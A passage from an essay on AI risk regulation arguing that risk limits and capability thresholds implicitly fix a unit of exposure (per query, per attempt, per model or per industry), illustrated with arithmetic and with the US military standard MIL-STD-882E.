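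The US military had a similar worry. Smith reports that its numerical levels are optional because a study sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that requiring numbers could lead to a "false sense of certainty". He recommends numbers mainly for hazards with severe consequences and words for programmes with little failure data, and AI catastrophe falls into both groups.

The sceptic is right about any single year. A figure of 4 in 100,000 should not be read as a measurement, and a developer at 5 in 100,000 is not clearly more dangerous than one at 3. But the effect of choosing the wrong unit grows with traffic, while an error in the estimate need not. Suppose the true risk per query is 100 times the estimate and stays there while traffic grows tenfold a year. Total risk is then ten times higher after one year and a thousand times higher after three, whatever its starting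 level. By then, a per-query limit has let total risk grow by more than the hundredfold error in the estimate.

The regulator can reconvert the limit every year, but the yearly total would be the fixed quantity in each conversion, so this is a total cap applied with a delay.

Capability thresholds also imply a unit of exposure, even when they include no numerical limit, because they contain what Stelling and colleagues call implicit risk tolerances. Suppose a model crosses a threshold and the developer adds safeguards that stop 98% of serious attempts. With 10 attempts a year, one gets through every five years on average. With 100 attempts a year, two get through every year, though the model hasn't crossed any new threshold. In practice, the threshold limits the risk per attempt but not the number of attempts. Each additional model that crosses it gets the same treatment, so the accepted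 risk also grows with the number of models.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a regulator or company first set a risk limit, then use a model of how harm could occur to find the capability thresholds and safeguards that should keep the risk below it. They concede that comprehensive models of this kind are extremely difficult to build, especially for a technology with so many uses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on their work, recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios. Any such model needs a figure for exposure, so its builders have to decide what to count and how much of it they expect. Evaluators could agree on that figure even if they disagreed about the probabilities.

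The mandatory table of probability levels in MIL-STD-882E is entirely in words, but it still has separate columns for a single item and for the fleet. A regulator who doesn't trust any estimate of AI risk could likewise write that a catastrophe should be unlikely in the life of one model, or unlikely in the life of the whole industry. With a hundred models in service, the second limit is much stricter.
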